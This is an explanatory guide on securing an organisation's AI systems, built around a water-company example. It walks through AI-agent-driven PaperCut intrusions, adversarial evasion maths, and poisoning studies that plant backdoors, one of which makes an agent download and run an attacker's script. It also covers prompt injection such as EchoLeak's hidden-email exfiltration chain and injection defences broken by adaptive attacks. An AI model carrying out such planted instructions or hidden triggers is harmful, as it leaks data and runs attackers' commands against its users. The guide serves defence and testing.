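PaperCut is print-management software that contains no AI but might easily run on the same network as the water company's agent. On 27 August 2026, its maker issued emergency patches for two flaws that attackers were already using, according to SC Media's *PaperCut MF/NG flaws attacked with hundreds of AI agents*. GreyNoise then reconstructed the work of one attacker, probably a Russian speaker, who directed hundreds of AI agents running on OpenAI's Codex software with a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek.

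| Time (UTC) | Event | Hours since the attacker began |
|---|---|---|
| 31 August, 14:44 | Attacker downloads the security notice and both versions of the software | 0 |
| 31 August, 18:39 | First break-in at a real target, in Australia | 3.9 |
| 31 August, 21:00 | Administrator control of that target's whole Windows network | 6.3 |
| 1 September, 08:30 | Mass campaign starts: 11 organisations in 26 seconds, 78 in the first hour | 17.8 |
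| 1 September, 23:12 | More than 223 systems breached | 32.5 |
| 2 September, 15:45 | Last break-in, for a total of at least 440 systems at 395 named organisations | 49.0 |

The 26 seconds came after a night of preparation, when the agents only had to launch a finished attack at many targets at once. The delay between patch and attack matters more to a defender than those 26 seconds. An organisation that installed the patch within four days was safe from this campaign, but one that patches on a fixed day each month probably was not. By 1 September, SANS Internet Storm Center's *SANS Stormcast Tuesday, September 1st, 2026* (2026) was also linking to a public exploit, so later attackers did not have to write their own.

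Patching could not protect anyone attacked before 27 August. Keeping the print server off the internet could have protected them, because this attacker built target lists from an internet scanning service. A web application firewall, which inspects requests before they reach the server, also stopped at least one of the attacks.

The attacker collected credentials from 280 of the 440 systems, but GreyNoise saw the attacker take full control of the Windows network at only 12 organisations. GreyNoise attributes the delays in going further to the attacker's inaction, so the low number is not evidence that the other organisations' defences worked. One route to full control used Windows flaws from 2021. Another needed no extra flaw, because PaperCut was running under an administrator's account or on the server that manages all the others. An assessor can check for the Windows flaws and this PaperCut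 setup in an afternoon.

Blackpoint Cyber's *Death by a Thousand PaperCuts* supports the account with different evidence. Blackpoint's researchers traced the attacks to the operator's own badly protected server and recovered files in which the coding agent had logged its failures, corrections and repeated attempts.

### Malicious models, plug-ins and packages

Fast patching requires trusting whoever supplies the patch, and attackers also exploit that trust. CERT-EU's *Cyber Brief (August 2026)* (2026) reports an attack on packages for the Rust programming language through a dependency, a package that other packages install automatically. The attackers gave their dependency a name that closely resembled a genuine one. The Mini Shai-Hulud and Miasma attacks of May and June 2026 also involved software packages.

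Agents add another kind of component, the skill, a bundle of instructions and sometimes code for a particular task. Li and colleagues point out that an extension brings new code, prompts and permissions into the trusted part of the system. A malicious extension can copy local files out of the system, and an update can make a harmless one malicious. Skills are also hard to inspect, because a plain-English instruction to send a file somewhere can do as much harm as a program, and a scanner that looks only for dangerous code will miss it.

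Tool servers that run on the user's machine are also packages. Padilla notes that they run under the user's identity and can access the user's files and settings where keys are often stored. A remote tool server is harder to control because its operator can change what a tool does after the customer has approved it, which researchers call a rug pull.

Some model file formats can contain code that runs when a program loads the file, so a format that stores only numbers is safer. A model may also have been trained on poisoned data, which checking the file's origin won't reveal. Several of the most common models in the Ollama scans had names ending in "latest", a label that can later point to a different file. If the model server has no login, a stranger can also replace the company's model with another.

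### Checking a component before and after installation

Suppose a purchasing clerk at the water company finds a free skill that reads delivery notes. The company first needs a list of approved components, which can be part of its register of AI tools, and it should block anything not on the list. The agent's account must not have permission to install software, because a malicious web page could otherwise persuade the agent to install something no employee would approve.

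The person checking should next confirm where the package comes from. They should start from the maker's own website and follow its link to the package, because people who search by name can end up with a look-alike. A valid digital signature shows that someone used the maker's signing key, but that person may have stolen the key, and even the maker may have bad intentions.

The company then pins the version by recording the exact release and a cryptographic hash, a short code that changes if the file does, for the component and each of its dependencies. A pinned component does not update itself, and the PaperCut victims were attacked through software they had not updated. Security fixes therefore need a short test and a deadline in days, while other new releases can wait a few weeks so that other users find any problems first.

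A remote tool server can't be pinned this way, but the company can save its tool list and compare it every day. Censys fingerprinted servers by hashing the names of their tools. To detect changes, the hash should also cover each tool's description and accepted inputs, since a rug pull may leave the name alone. The comparison won't detect a change in what a tool does if its listing stays the same, which is a reason to give remote tools little access.

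The isolated test runs on a machine that the company can wipe afterwards, with invented suppliers and fake keys. The tester gives the skill an ordinary delivery note and records which files it opens and which addresses it contacts. The skill fails if it opens the key file, which it does not need for reading delivery notes. Passing the test does not prove that the skill is safe, because malicious code can stay inactive until a certain date or when it detects a test machine. The limits on the skill's network access should therefore stay in place after the test.

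The company should plan how to remove a skill before installing it. Deleting a malicious skill does not stop an attacker from using keys it has already copied, so the plan must list every key the skill can access and name who will cancel each one. The company should not install the skill until it knows which keys to cancel. The plan must also cover dependencies, scheduled jobs and anything the skill wrote into the agent's memory. The company should rehearse the removal once on the test machine and time it.

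## Testing the model for manipulated inputs and poisoned data

Suppose the water company gives the clerks who handle its invoices a small model that scores each invoice for signs of fraud and holds suspicious ones for review. Logins, patches and pinned versions protect the software around the model, but they don't stop a thief from wording an invoice so that it gets a low score.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) maintains a common vocabulary for attacks such as manipulated inputs and poisoned data in its report AI 100-2. The 2025 edition, *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), classifies attacks by the kind of AI system, the stage at which the attack happens, and the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge.

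### Evasion, poisoning and theft

Evasion happens after deployment, as with the retailer's doctored receipt and the thief's carefully worded invoice. The attacker often alters the input so slightly that a person sees no difference.

In data poisoning, an attacker adds or changes some of the examples used to train a model. Some attackers want to make the whole model useless, which its owner will probably notice because accuracy drops everywhere. Others want it to fail on a few chosen cases, such as one supplier's invoices. In a backdoor attack, the model behaves normally until an input contains a trigger, such as a certain phrase, and then does what the attacker trained it to do.

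Model extraction is NIST's term for stealing a model through its answers. The attacker wants the model's design or its weights, the numbers set during training.

The attacker's knowledge of the model matters as much as the type of attack. In a white-box attack, the attacker has full knowledge of the model, including its weights. In a black-box attack, the attacker can only send inputs and see the results. Many real cases fall between the two.

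### Why small changes can flip a decision

Suppose the fraud model uses three features, each on a scale from 0 to 1. It multiplies them by the weights 2, −1 and 3, adds the results and holds the invoice if the total is above zero. The thief can change each feature by at most 0.1.

| Feature | Weight | Original value | Altered value | Effect on the score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Urgent wording | 2 | 0.3 | 0.2 | −0.2 |
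| Match with past orders | −1 | 0.7 | 0.8 | −0.1 |
| Recent change of bank details | 3 | 0.2 | 0.1 | −0.3 |
| Total score | | 0.5 | −0.1 | −0.6 |

No single change is enough, but together they push the score below zero and the model lets the invoice through.

The same reasoning works for any linear score, meaning one that multiplies each feature by a fixed weight and adds the results. If the attacker changes each feature *i* by *dᵢ*, the score changes by *w₁d₁ + w₂d₂ + … + wₙdₙ*. No feature may change by more than *e* in either direction, so each term can contribute at most *e* times the absolute value of its weight.

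Largest shift = *e* × (|*w₁*| + |*w₂*| + … + |*wₙ*|)

The attacker achieves this shift by moving every feature by the full *e*, up or down depending on the sign of its weight. Here the shift is 0.1 × (2 + 1 + 3) = 0.6, which exceeds the original score of 0.5. By the same formula, no combination of changes will release this invoice if each feature changes by less than 0.5 ÷ 6, or about 0.083.

When a model has more features, an attacker can make much smaller changes to each one. If a model has 1,000 features and every weight has an absolute value of 2, changing each feature by 0.001 can shift the score by 2. Random changes of the same size would mostly cancel out and typically shift it by only about 0.06. A test that adds random noise to the inputs can therefore make a fragile model look safe.

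According to *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples* (2016), Goodfellow and colleagues made this argument in 2014 and concluded that even a simple linear model is vulnerable if its inputs have enough dimensions. They then extended the attack to neural networks in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014). Because a neural network does not have one fixed weight per feature, the attacker instead uses the gradient, a list of slopes that shows how much the model's error would rise or fall if each input number changed slightly. Anyone with the model file can calculate it.

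Altered input = original input + *e* × sign of the gradient

The attacker then trims any value outside the valid range, such as 0 to 255 for pixel brightness, as *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019) explains. In one of Goodfellow's tests, a network misclassified 89.4 per cent of the altered inputs, with an average confidence of 97.6 per cent. A later method, projected gradient descent, takes many small steps, recalculates the gradient after each one and keeps the total change within the allowed limit.

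Vassilev and colleagues trace the idea of evasion, which is older than these networks, to work by Kearns and Li in 1988 and to attacks on linear spam filters in 2004. In 2013, two groups, one led by Szegedy and the other by Biggio, independently used gradients to find inputs that evade a model.

Goodfellow and colleagues suspected that neural networks are vulnerable because they behave too much like linear models. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested this and found that the networks were less linear in the direction of the attack than in random directions, the opposite of what the hypothesis predicts. The linear example therefore shows how small changes add up, but it does not fully explain why neural networks fail. Testers can use gradient attacks without a full explanation.

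### How a weak host helps the attacker

A stranger who sends invoices to the water company has to guess what the model will accept. The only feedback is whether the company pays, perhaps weeks later, and every failed attempt may alert a clerk. An intruder on a weakly protected host has better options than guessing.

An intruder with a stolen copy of the model can calculate its gradient and try thousands of versions of an invoice on another computer. The intruder can then send only the one that works, so the company's logs will show a single ordinary-looking invoice.

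An attacker without the model file can do nearly as well with unlimited queries. Recent black-box attacks typically need fewer than 1,000 queries, according to Vassilev and colleagues. At ten queries a second, a server with no login or rate limit would answer that many in under two minutes. The attack is easier if the server returns exact scores, because the attacker can see whether each change to the input helped. If it returns only "hold" or "pass", the attacker has to search for the point where the answer changes.

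Exact scores also make some models easy to steal. An intruder could copy the three-feature model with four queries, by setting all the features to 0 and then each one alone to 1. The answers would be 0, 2, −1 and 3, which are the constant (here zero) and the three weights. Larger models are much harder to copy. Vassilev and colleagues cite work showing that extracting an exact copy is impossible in general and that even copying a model's behaviour can take a prohibitive amount of computation. But an attacker may only need a rough copy, because inputs that fool one model often fool another. Researchers used such a copy to find ways past Proofpoint's email protection.

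Poisoning requires a way to change the training data. If every employee account can write to the training folder, an intruder with one stolen password can add fraudulent invoices and label them genuine. Write access to the supplier database also helps with evasion. The model gets its third feature, the recent change of bank details, from that database, so rewording the invoice does not change this feature. If the thief cannot change it, they can shift the score by at most 0.1 × (2 + 1) = 0.3, and the invoice stays on hold with a score of 0.2. An intruder who can edit the database can shift the score by the full 0.6.

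### The October 2025 poisoning study

The water company can lock its own training folder, but it has no control over the text a vendor uses to train a language model. Anyone can publish a web page that ends up in that text. In October 2025, Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute released a study of data poisoning, which the AI Security Institute's *Examining backdoor data poisoning at scale* calls the largest to date.

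Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained 72 language models from scratch for *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*. The models had 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns). The researchers gave each size about 20 tokens (pieces of words) per parameter, so the largest models saw more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training text. For the two smaller sizes, they also tried half and double the amount of clean text, and they trained every combination three times.

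Each poisoned document began with a passage of ordinary text, followed by a trigger (the word SUDO in angle brackets) and several hundred random tokens. The poisoning was meant to make the model write gibberish after the trigger and behave normally otherwise. To test this, the researchers gave the models 300 test passages with and without the trigger and measured how unpredictable their output was.

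Attacks with 100 poisoned documents failed, but attacks with 250 worked at every model size. In the largest models, 250 documents made up 0.00016 per cent of the training tokens. Earlier researchers had assumed that an attacker needed to control a fixed percentage of the data. On that assumption, if 250 documents were enough for the smallest model, the largest would have needed more than 5,000.

The backdoor only made the model produce gibberish, a nuisance that users would notice. The researchers did not test whether it survives the later training that turns a raw model into an assistant. In a separate experiment, they taught an existing model to switch from English to German after a trigger, and further training on clean text slowly weakened the effect. Anthropic says in its account of the study that it is unclear whether the pattern holds for larger models or more harmful behaviour. It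 also argues that an attacker's main difficulty is getting any text into the training data, since someone who controls one web page can make it longer.

A small organisation may learn more from the study's experiments on fine-tuning, which means training an existing model further on a smaller set of examples. The researchers planted a backdoor that made Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct comply with harmful requests it would normally refuse. Again, the number of poisoned examples mattered most, and increasing the clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference. A company therefore cannot rely on a large amount of clean data to offset a few poisoned examples.

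Larger models may be more vulnerable to data poisoning. In *Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs*, Bowen and colleagues tested 24 models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters and found that larger ones generally learned harmful behaviour faster from small amounts of harmful data. One model family, Gemma-2, seemed to show the opposite trend.

### A backdoor that runs commands

In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (October 2026), Hu, Hu and colleagues followed up on two of the questions that the 2025 study had left open: whether a backdoor can survive later training and whether it can do more harm than producing gibberish. They trained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens of web text. They poisoned up to 0.1 per cent of that text, then used only clean data to turn the models into agents that run commands on a computer. The backdoor was meant to make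 an agent download a script from the attacker's address and run it. The attacker could rewrite that script at any time without having to change the model.

The most effective poisoned documents used ordinary prose instead of sample conversations, and stated as a fact that a certain trigger called for the malicious command. One looked like a programmer's note about a routine repair. The two triggers tested were a row of ten rare punctuation marks and any file path containing the word "anthropic". Such a file path can come up in normal work, so the attacker would not have to send the agent anything.

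| Model size | Success with the file path | Success with the rare punctuation |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion parameters | 13.1% | 2.1% |
| 1.7 billion parameters | 51.9% | 4.0% |
| 4 billion parameters | 92.7% | 10.5% |

The agent had 32 tries at each request, and one try that produced the command was enough to count as a success, so the success rate for a single try is lower than these figures. A poisoning rate of 0.1 per cent means about 500,000 documents, far more than the 250 in the earlier study. With only 2,500 documents and the rare punctuation, the largest model still produced the command on 1.4 per cent of requests. But that figure comes from a single training run, and a run with 20 times as many poisoned documents reached only 0.8 per cent, so chance affected both results.

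The rise with model size is consistent with the constant number of poisoned samples in the 2025 study. Hu and colleagues trained every model on the same amount of text, whereas Souly and colleagues trained larger models on more. Larger models may learn the poison more easily, and the extra clean text may roughly offset this effect. Neither study tested models as large as today's leading ones, and Nicholas Carlini and Javier Rando worked on both, so an independent replication would be valuable.

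The most worrying result for a buyer is that the poisoned models looked normal. On standard tests of general ability, the poisoned 4-billion-parameter models averaged 58.5 per cent and the unpoisoned ones 58.3 per cent. The poisoned models almost never produced the command when a request did not contain the trigger. The water company could therefore test a rented model on thousands of ordinary emails and still not detect a backdoor whose trigger it does not know.

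### Planning the test

The company can test its own fraud model much more thoroughly. Before starting, the tester writes down which attackers to imitate and gives each an attack budget, a limit on the changes, queries and computing time that attacker may use. The budgets below are invented examples.

| Attacker | What the attacker has | Attack budget |
|---|---|---|
| Stranger who sends invoices | Learns only whether the company paid | 10 attempts |
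| Intruder with a clerk's password | Sees the model's score for any invoice | 1,000 queries |
| Intruder with the model file | Knows the weights and the defences | A week of computing time |
| Intruder with access to the training folder | Can add or relabel records | 10, 50 or 250 records |

The assessment of the host shows which attackers are realistic. If a clerk's account can open the model file, the company has to assume that an attacker has a copy.

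The budget must also define which changes are allowed, because a limit of 0.1 per feature means little for a real invoice. The thief can reword the text, change the layout or blur a scan, but the invoice still has to request payment into the thief's account. The test should also include simple tricks. Vassilev and colleagues describe a study in which researchers examined 4,600 web pages that a commercial phishing detector had marked as uncertain. They found 100 that attackers had manipulated, using cropping, masking and blurring rather than gradient-based methods.

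The main result is robust accuracy, the share of test cases the model still gets right after the attacker has used the whole budget. A case the model got wrong before the attack also counts as wrong. In this invented example, the tester alters only the fraudulent invoices, since a thief has no reason to make a genuine one look suspicious.

| Test invoices | Correct before the attack | Correct after the attack |
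|---|---|---|
| 200 fraudulent | 180 (90%) | 120 (60%) |
| 800 genuine | 760 (95%) | 760 (95%) |
| All 1,000 | 940 (94%) | 880 (88%) |

The model now misses 80 of the 200 fraudulent invoices instead of 20, so the company should judge it by its 60 per cent detection rate rather than the overall figure of 88 per cent. With only 200 cases, the true detection rate could plausibly lie between 53 and 67 per cent.

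NIST does not set a minimum result, because the acceptable risk depends on the use. The company can derive a pass mark from its expected losses. If it expects 20 fraudulent invoices a year at 5,000 euros each, and nobody else would catch them, it would lose 100,000 euros a year without the model. To reduce the expected loss to 25,000 euros, the model must catch at least 75 per cent of them under attack. If it catches only 60 per cent, the expected loss is 40,000 euros and the model fails. The company should set the pass mark before the test so that the result does not influence it.

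A good result can also mean that the tester's attacks were weak. Published defences have repeatedly been broken by later attacks. Vassilev and colleagues cite work by Tramèr and others, who defeated 13 defences with adaptive attacks, which are designed around a particular defence. The tester therefore needs to know how the company's defences work. If attacks that use the model file succeed less often than attacks without it, the test is flawed, because an attacker who has the file can also use the methods that don't need it.

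To test for poisoning, the tester works with a separate copy of the training data. The tester invents a supplier, adds ten fraudulent invoices from it labelled as genuine, retrains the model and checks whether it now accepts similar invoices. The test is then repeated with 50 and 250 records. The number of poisoned records is more informative here than their percentage of the data, given the 2025 study's findings on fine-tuning. The tester should also try to add a harmless marked record to the real folder from an ordinary account, and see whether the system refuses it or anyone notices. If the record gets in, the tester removes it before the next training run.

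To test for model theft, the tester sends queries from a clerk's account until something stops them, trains a copy of the model on the answers, and uses the copy to prepare fraudulent invoices. The share of those invoices that get past the real model shows how useful the copy would be to an attacker.

### Defences and their costs

In adversarial training, the developer repeatedly attacks the model by generating altered inputs, then trains it on those inputs with their correct labels. This is one of the few defences that have held up against strong attacks, but if the developer takes ten gradient steps to create each altered input, training needs roughly eleven times as much computation. The increase hardly matters for a small fraud model, but it is a very heavy burden for a large language model. A customer who rents a model usually cannot retrain it this way.

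Adversarial training also lowers accuracy on normal inputs. Suppose it raises the share of fraudulent invoices caught under attack from 60 to 75 per cent, but lowers the share of genuine invoices handled correctly from 95 to 92 per cent. With about 10,000 genuine invoices a year, clerks would have to check 300 more. At five minutes each and 40 euros an hour, the extra checks would cost 1,000 euros, while the training would save 15,000 euros in fraud. In a hospital, 300 more false alarms could do much more harm.

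Randomised smoothing and formal verification offer mathematical guarantees like the one for the linear score. Randomised smoothing runs the model on many noisy versions of an input and takes the most common answer, but this reduces accuracy. Formal verification proves that no change within a set limit can alter the result, but it becomes too slow for large networks. Both guarantees cover only changes within a set limit, which a completely rewritten invoice would probably exceed.

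Input checks are meant to catch manipulated inputs before they reach the model. Companies could use a second model for this, but Vassilev and colleagues report that detecting such inputs is as difficult as building a model that resists them. In one study, researchers got past ten detection methods. A detector that wrongly flagged 2 per cent of genuine invoices would also add about 200 checks a year, or 17 hours of work. Comparing the bank details on the invoice with those in the supplier database is cheaper and more reliable, because the thief cannot change the outcome by rewording the text. This comparison depends on keeping intruders out of that database.

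Query limits slow down both evasion and theft, and they barely hinder clerks who submit only about 40 invoices a working day. The company can also show clerks the decision without the exact score, though some may find the score useful for deciding what to check first. Vassilev and colleagues warn that determined attackers can get around query limits, presumably by methods such as using several stolen accounts.

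The company can defend against poisoning by cleaning its data or controlling where the data comes from. To clean the data, the developer looks for records that differ from the rest or that make the model less accurate when included in training. Cleaning works better against large amounts of poisoned data than small amounts. A filter that removed 90 per cent of 2,500 poisoned documents would leave 250, which was enough to make a model produce gibberish in the 2025 study.

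Data provenance means recording where each training record came from, who added it, who labelled it and when. The company can then limit who may write to the training folder, require a second person to approve new labels and use hashes to detect later changes. This takes staff time, and the company may have to discard useful old records of unknown origin. It also does not help if a trusted source supplies bad data. But if the company discovers poisoned records, it can find everything else from the same source, remove it and retrain from an earlier clean copy.

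The company can ask the vendor of a rented language model how it selects and screens training data, but cannot verify the answer. Hu and colleagues consider it more practical to check the agent's actions, because nobody can guarantee clean data. Whatever the trigger is, the agent still has to run the attacker's command to do harm, and software outside the model can block that command. The water company's agent has no reason to download and run scripts, so the company can forbid this without losing anything.

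## Handling instructions hidden in outside content

An attacker doesn't need a backdoor if the model will follow instructions in incoming messages. Anyone who knows the water company's supplier address can write to its agent and easily include a sentence meant for the agent rather than the clerks.

### Why a model cannot tell instructions from data

In the refund example, the model receives the company's standing instructions, the clerk's request and the supplier's email as one sequence of tokens and predicts its reply from that sequence. Developers often label each part and train the model to give the company's instructions more weight. But the labels are tokens too, and they influence the prediction in the same way as the rest of the text, so an email that sounds enough like an instruction from the company can have the same effect as one.

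In direct prompt injection, the attacker is the user, such as a customer who tells the retailer's chatbot to forget the refund policy. In indirect prompt injection, the attacker plants text in something the application will read while it works for somebody else. David C gives the example of a job applicant whose CV contains hidden text telling a recruiter's model to approve it for interview. Indirect injection is the water company's main concern. An organisation can limit what a customer's account is allowed to do, but an indirect attacker needs no account, because the agent acts with the permissions of an employee who may never see the text.

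### Why the comparison with database injection misleads

The name "prompt injection" reminds many programmers of SQL injection, in which a visitor's text becomes part of a database command, as CodeWall says happened at McKinsey. Programmers prevent this with parameterised queries, in which the program sends the database a command with blanks and sends the visitor's text separately to fill them. The text can't change the command, whatever it contains.

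In December 2025, David C argued on the NCSC's blog that comparing prompt injection to SQL injection is dangerous because it leads developers to expect a similar fix. Programmers can enforce the separation between instructions and data in a database because the database treats them differently, but a language model does not. Developers can filter the input, mark the outside text or train the model to ignore instructions in it, but each method only makes an attack less likely to work.

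He recommends treating the model as an "inherently confusable deputy", meaning a confused deputy that nobody can fully fix. Designers should assume that some injections will succeed and use ordinary software to limit what those injections can do. If an organisation can't tolerate the remaining risk, the task may be unsuitable for a language model. He also warns buyers about products that claim to "stop" prompt injection.

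He also worries that if companies build language models into most of their applications without planning for prompt injection, a wave of breaches may follow, as happened with SQL injection. People first described SQL injection in the 1990s, but attacks peaked around 2010, after databases had become a core part of many websites and few owners had protected their sites.

The comparison with SQL injection is still useful in one respect, because software around a model can work somewhat like a parameterised query, which fixes the command before the untrusted text arrives. David C recommends such designs, but he objects to expecting the model to separate instructions from data.

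### EchoLeak

In January 2025, researchers at Aim Security's Aim Labs found that a single email could make Microsoft 365 Copilot leak an organisation's data. Copilot is an assistant that answers employees' questions using their emails and files. *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) describes the attack.

An attacker sends an employee an email that contains hidden instructions for Copilot but no malware. The instructions are worded as a request to the employee, so Microsoft's injection filter lets the email through. When the employee later asks Copilot a question, Copilot searches for relevant material, finds the email and adds it to a prompt that also contains internal documents. The model follows the email's instructions and puts confidential details into a web address in its answer.

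Another filter should remove the outside link, but it does not recognise the format. The employee's software then loads the address automatically, as if fetching a picture. The software is supposed to contact only approved sites, so the attack sends the request through a Microsoft service on the approved list. The request reaches the attacker's server with the stolen data in the address.

Security researchers call this a zero-click attack because the employee doesn't have to click anything, though they do have to use Copilot. The email also includes an instruction for Copilot not to mention it, so the most suspicious thing the employee would see is a broken image.

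The data left through the software that displayed Copilot's answer. Copilot couldn't send emails on its own, so an assessor would not have found this route from a list of its tools. Assessors should therefore also check whether the display loads images or link previews from outside sources, and switch this off if nobody needs it.

Nobody has shown that EchoLeak harmed a real organisation. Microsoft corrected the flaw on its own servers in May 2025, and the public notice followed on 11 June. Microsoft said nobody had exploited the flaw in the wild, according to SC Media's *Microsoft 365 Copilot ‘zero-click’ vulnerability enabled data exfiltration*, but outsiders can't check Microsoft's logs. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency also listed exploitation as "none" in the public vulnerability record, GCVE's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025), but it made that assessment three days after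 the notice appeared. Researchers proved that prompt injection could steal data from a widely used product. Reddy and Gujral go further than the evidence supports when they describe EchoLeak as the first known case of prompt injection "weaponized" to steal data from a production system.

The same record contains two severity scores for the flaw, 9.3 out of 10 from Microsoft and 7.5 from the US National Vulnerability Database. Both organizations rated the attack as easy and the possible loss of confidential data as high. Microsoft's score is higher because it also includes effects beyond the vulnerable component and a small risk of altered data.

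### How filters and training perform against persistent attackers

Published tests of injection defences often report attack success rates close to zero. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, argued that these results were misleading because the testers had used fixed lists of known attacks or weak automated ones. They attacked 12 published defences, some against prompt injection and others against jailbreaks, in which users try to get a model to break its rules. For each defence, they used a program that proposed an attack and revised it based on the result. More than 500 people also took part in an online competition to break the defences by hand.

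Most of the defences failed more than 90 per cent of the time. Two of them changed the prompt, one by marking parts of the text and the other by repeating the user's request after the outside content. The attack success rate against these two rose from as low as 1 per cent with fixed attacks to over 95 per cent. Against Meta SecAlign, a model trained to resist injection, the rate rose from 2 to 96 per cent. Attacks got past three of the four filters more than 90 per cent of the time, and past the fourth, PIGuard, 71 per cent of the time. Combining several filters did not solve the problem.

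Many of the successful texts looked like ordinary office rules. One claimed that company policy required deleting a temporary file whenever somebody moved a meeting. A filter that blocked such sentences would also block a lot of genuine mail.

Nasr and colleagues gave the attackers generous resources to test whether the defences could be broken at all. In the filter tests, the attacking program could see the filter's confidence score, which a stranger sending emails could not. The results are therefore of little use for estimating the resources a real attack would need. Nasr and colleagues still consider filters useful against unsophisticated attackers.

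In *AutoDojo*, Ma, Li and colleagues (2026) gave the attacker much less to work with. They told their attacking program only whether an injection had worked, and they gave it six rounds to improve the injection. They tested ten defences on five models. The table shows the results for three of the defences on GPT-4o-mini, an older and smaller OpenAI model.

| Defence | Success of a fixed attack | Success after six rounds | Loss of usefulness without an attack |
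|---|---|---|---|
| PIGuard, a filter | 0.0% | 28.0% | A quarter to a half of the tasks it could otherwise do |
| ProtectAI, a filter | 7.2% | 15.4% | A quarter to a half of the tasks it could otherwise do |
| DRIFT, which restricts tool calls and also uses a model to judge instructions | 2.6% | 6.4% | 18 percentage points |

The two filters made the agent less useful because they also removed harmless content it needed. Progent, which limits the agent's tool calls to those that seem necessary for the request, let 7.7 per cent of the improved attacks through and reduced the agent's usefulness by at most 7 percentage points.

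How the clerk words a request also affects the risk. Ma and colleagues separated specified requests, which name an action such as paying the bill in a certain file, from open-ended ones, which leave the action to outside content, such as doing everything on a web page's to-do list. With PIGuard, attacks succeeded in 54.2 per cent of the open-ended cases and 17.3 per cent of the specified ones. If the user tells the agent to do whatever a page says, the attacker can write the injection as an ordinary item on the list. The water company can reduce this risk at no cost by having clerks choose from a few fixed requests.

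Some newer models resist injection fairly well without added defences. The fixed attack worked only 0.3 per cent of the time on Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a better test, a public competition in which 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models in 41 scenarios. In most scenarios, an attack counted only if the agent performed the harmful action and its reply gave no sign of it. Attacks succeeded against every model, with success rates per attempt ranging from 0.5 per cent for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5 per cent for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro.

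Participants could read the conversation before the injection and knew exactly which action they had to cause. Dziemian and colleagues therefore regard their rates as an upper limit for attacks in which the attacker gets a single message and can't respond to the agent. The models date from 2025. The organisers have since repeated the competition with newer ones, most recently in August 2026, according to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026).

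These rates measure something different from those of Nasr and colleagues, which look far worse. The competition's rates are the share of all attempts that succeeded, while Nasr and colleagues mostly counted the share of cases in which a search that could involve many attempts eventually found a working attack.

### How small risks add up over many attempts

A success rate of 1 per cent per attempt offers little reassurance when an attacker can send another email at almost no cost. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p* and the attempts are independent, the probability that all *n* attempts fail is (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

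Chance of at least one success = 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

For 100 attempts at 1 per cent each, this is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ = 1 − 0.366 = 0.634, or about 63 per cent.

| Success rate per attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts | 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1.0% | 9.5% | 63.2% |
| 0.5% | 4.9% | 39.4% | 99.3% |
| 1% | 9.6% | 63.4% | Over 99.9% |
| 8.5% | 58.9% | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% |

The company can also use the formula to work out how good a defence would have to be. To keep the chance of a successful attack below 5 per cent over 100 attempts, the success rate per attempt must be below about 1 in 1,950. To demonstrate this with 95 per cent confidence, a tester would need to make nearly 6,000 attempts, all as good as the attacker's, without any succeeding.

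Real attempts are seldom independent. If an attacker sends the same email 100 times and the model reacts the same way each time, the copies amount to one attempt and the chance of success stays near 1 per cent. Success rates also differ between attackers. Suppose half of all attackers never succeed and the other half succeed 2 per cent of the time, which averages to 1 per cent. An attacker picked at random who makes 100 attempts then has a 43 per cent chance of at least one success, instead of the 63 per cent expected if every attacker had a 1 per cent rate. For an attacker from the capable half, the chance is 87 per cent.

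The risk is higher if the attacker learns from each attempt. If the chance of success starts at 1 per cent and rises by a tenth of a percentage point with every email, an attacker who sends 50 emails has an 83 per cent chance of succeeding at least once, compared with 39 per cent if the chance stays at 1 per cent. The attacker can also reuse wording that works. Dziemian and colleagues found attack strategies that worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on several families of models, and a small number of skilled participants had a disproportionate influence on the results.

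In the same competition, successes rose roughly in line with attempts, so the overall success rate stayed fairly steady. That steady rate doesn't show that the attempts were independent, because participants copied what had worked and could switch between models and scenarios.

The defender can also break the pattern by reacting to early attempts. David C expects attackers will usually have to refine their attacks, so failed tool calls may give an early warning. If the water company blocks a sender after three suspicious emails, that sender can't go on to send a hundred. An attacker with many addresses will be able to make more attempts.

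### Designs that fix the plan before reading the content

Designers can avoid relying on the model to resist hidden instructions by deciding what the agent will do before it reads anything from outside. The best-known such design is CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues at Google and ETH Zurich published in 2025. None of the 12 defences that Nasr and colleagues broke worked this way.

Suppose a clerk asks the agent to update a delivery date from a chlorine supplier's latest email. CaMeL gives this request to a planning model, which never sees the email. The planning model writes a short program that finds the email, extracts the date and enters it in the order. A separate model, which has no tools, reads the email and returns the date. If the email also contains an instruction to forward the company's contracts, it may fool this model, but the model's answer can only go where the program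 expects a date. Ordinary software runs the program and tracks the source of every value. Before each tool call, it checks a written policy, which might forbid putting anything from a supplier's email in the field for bank details.

In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) measured how well CaMeL protects multi-agent systems and how much it reduces their ability to complete tasks. Averaged over five models, CaMeL reduced the attack success rate from 12.9 to 0.2 per cent. On a separate set of professional tasks, it reduced the share completed by 21.6 percentage points on average, and by 13.4 points for the two strongest models. Part of the difficulty is that the planning model has to write its program before it sees what the tools return.

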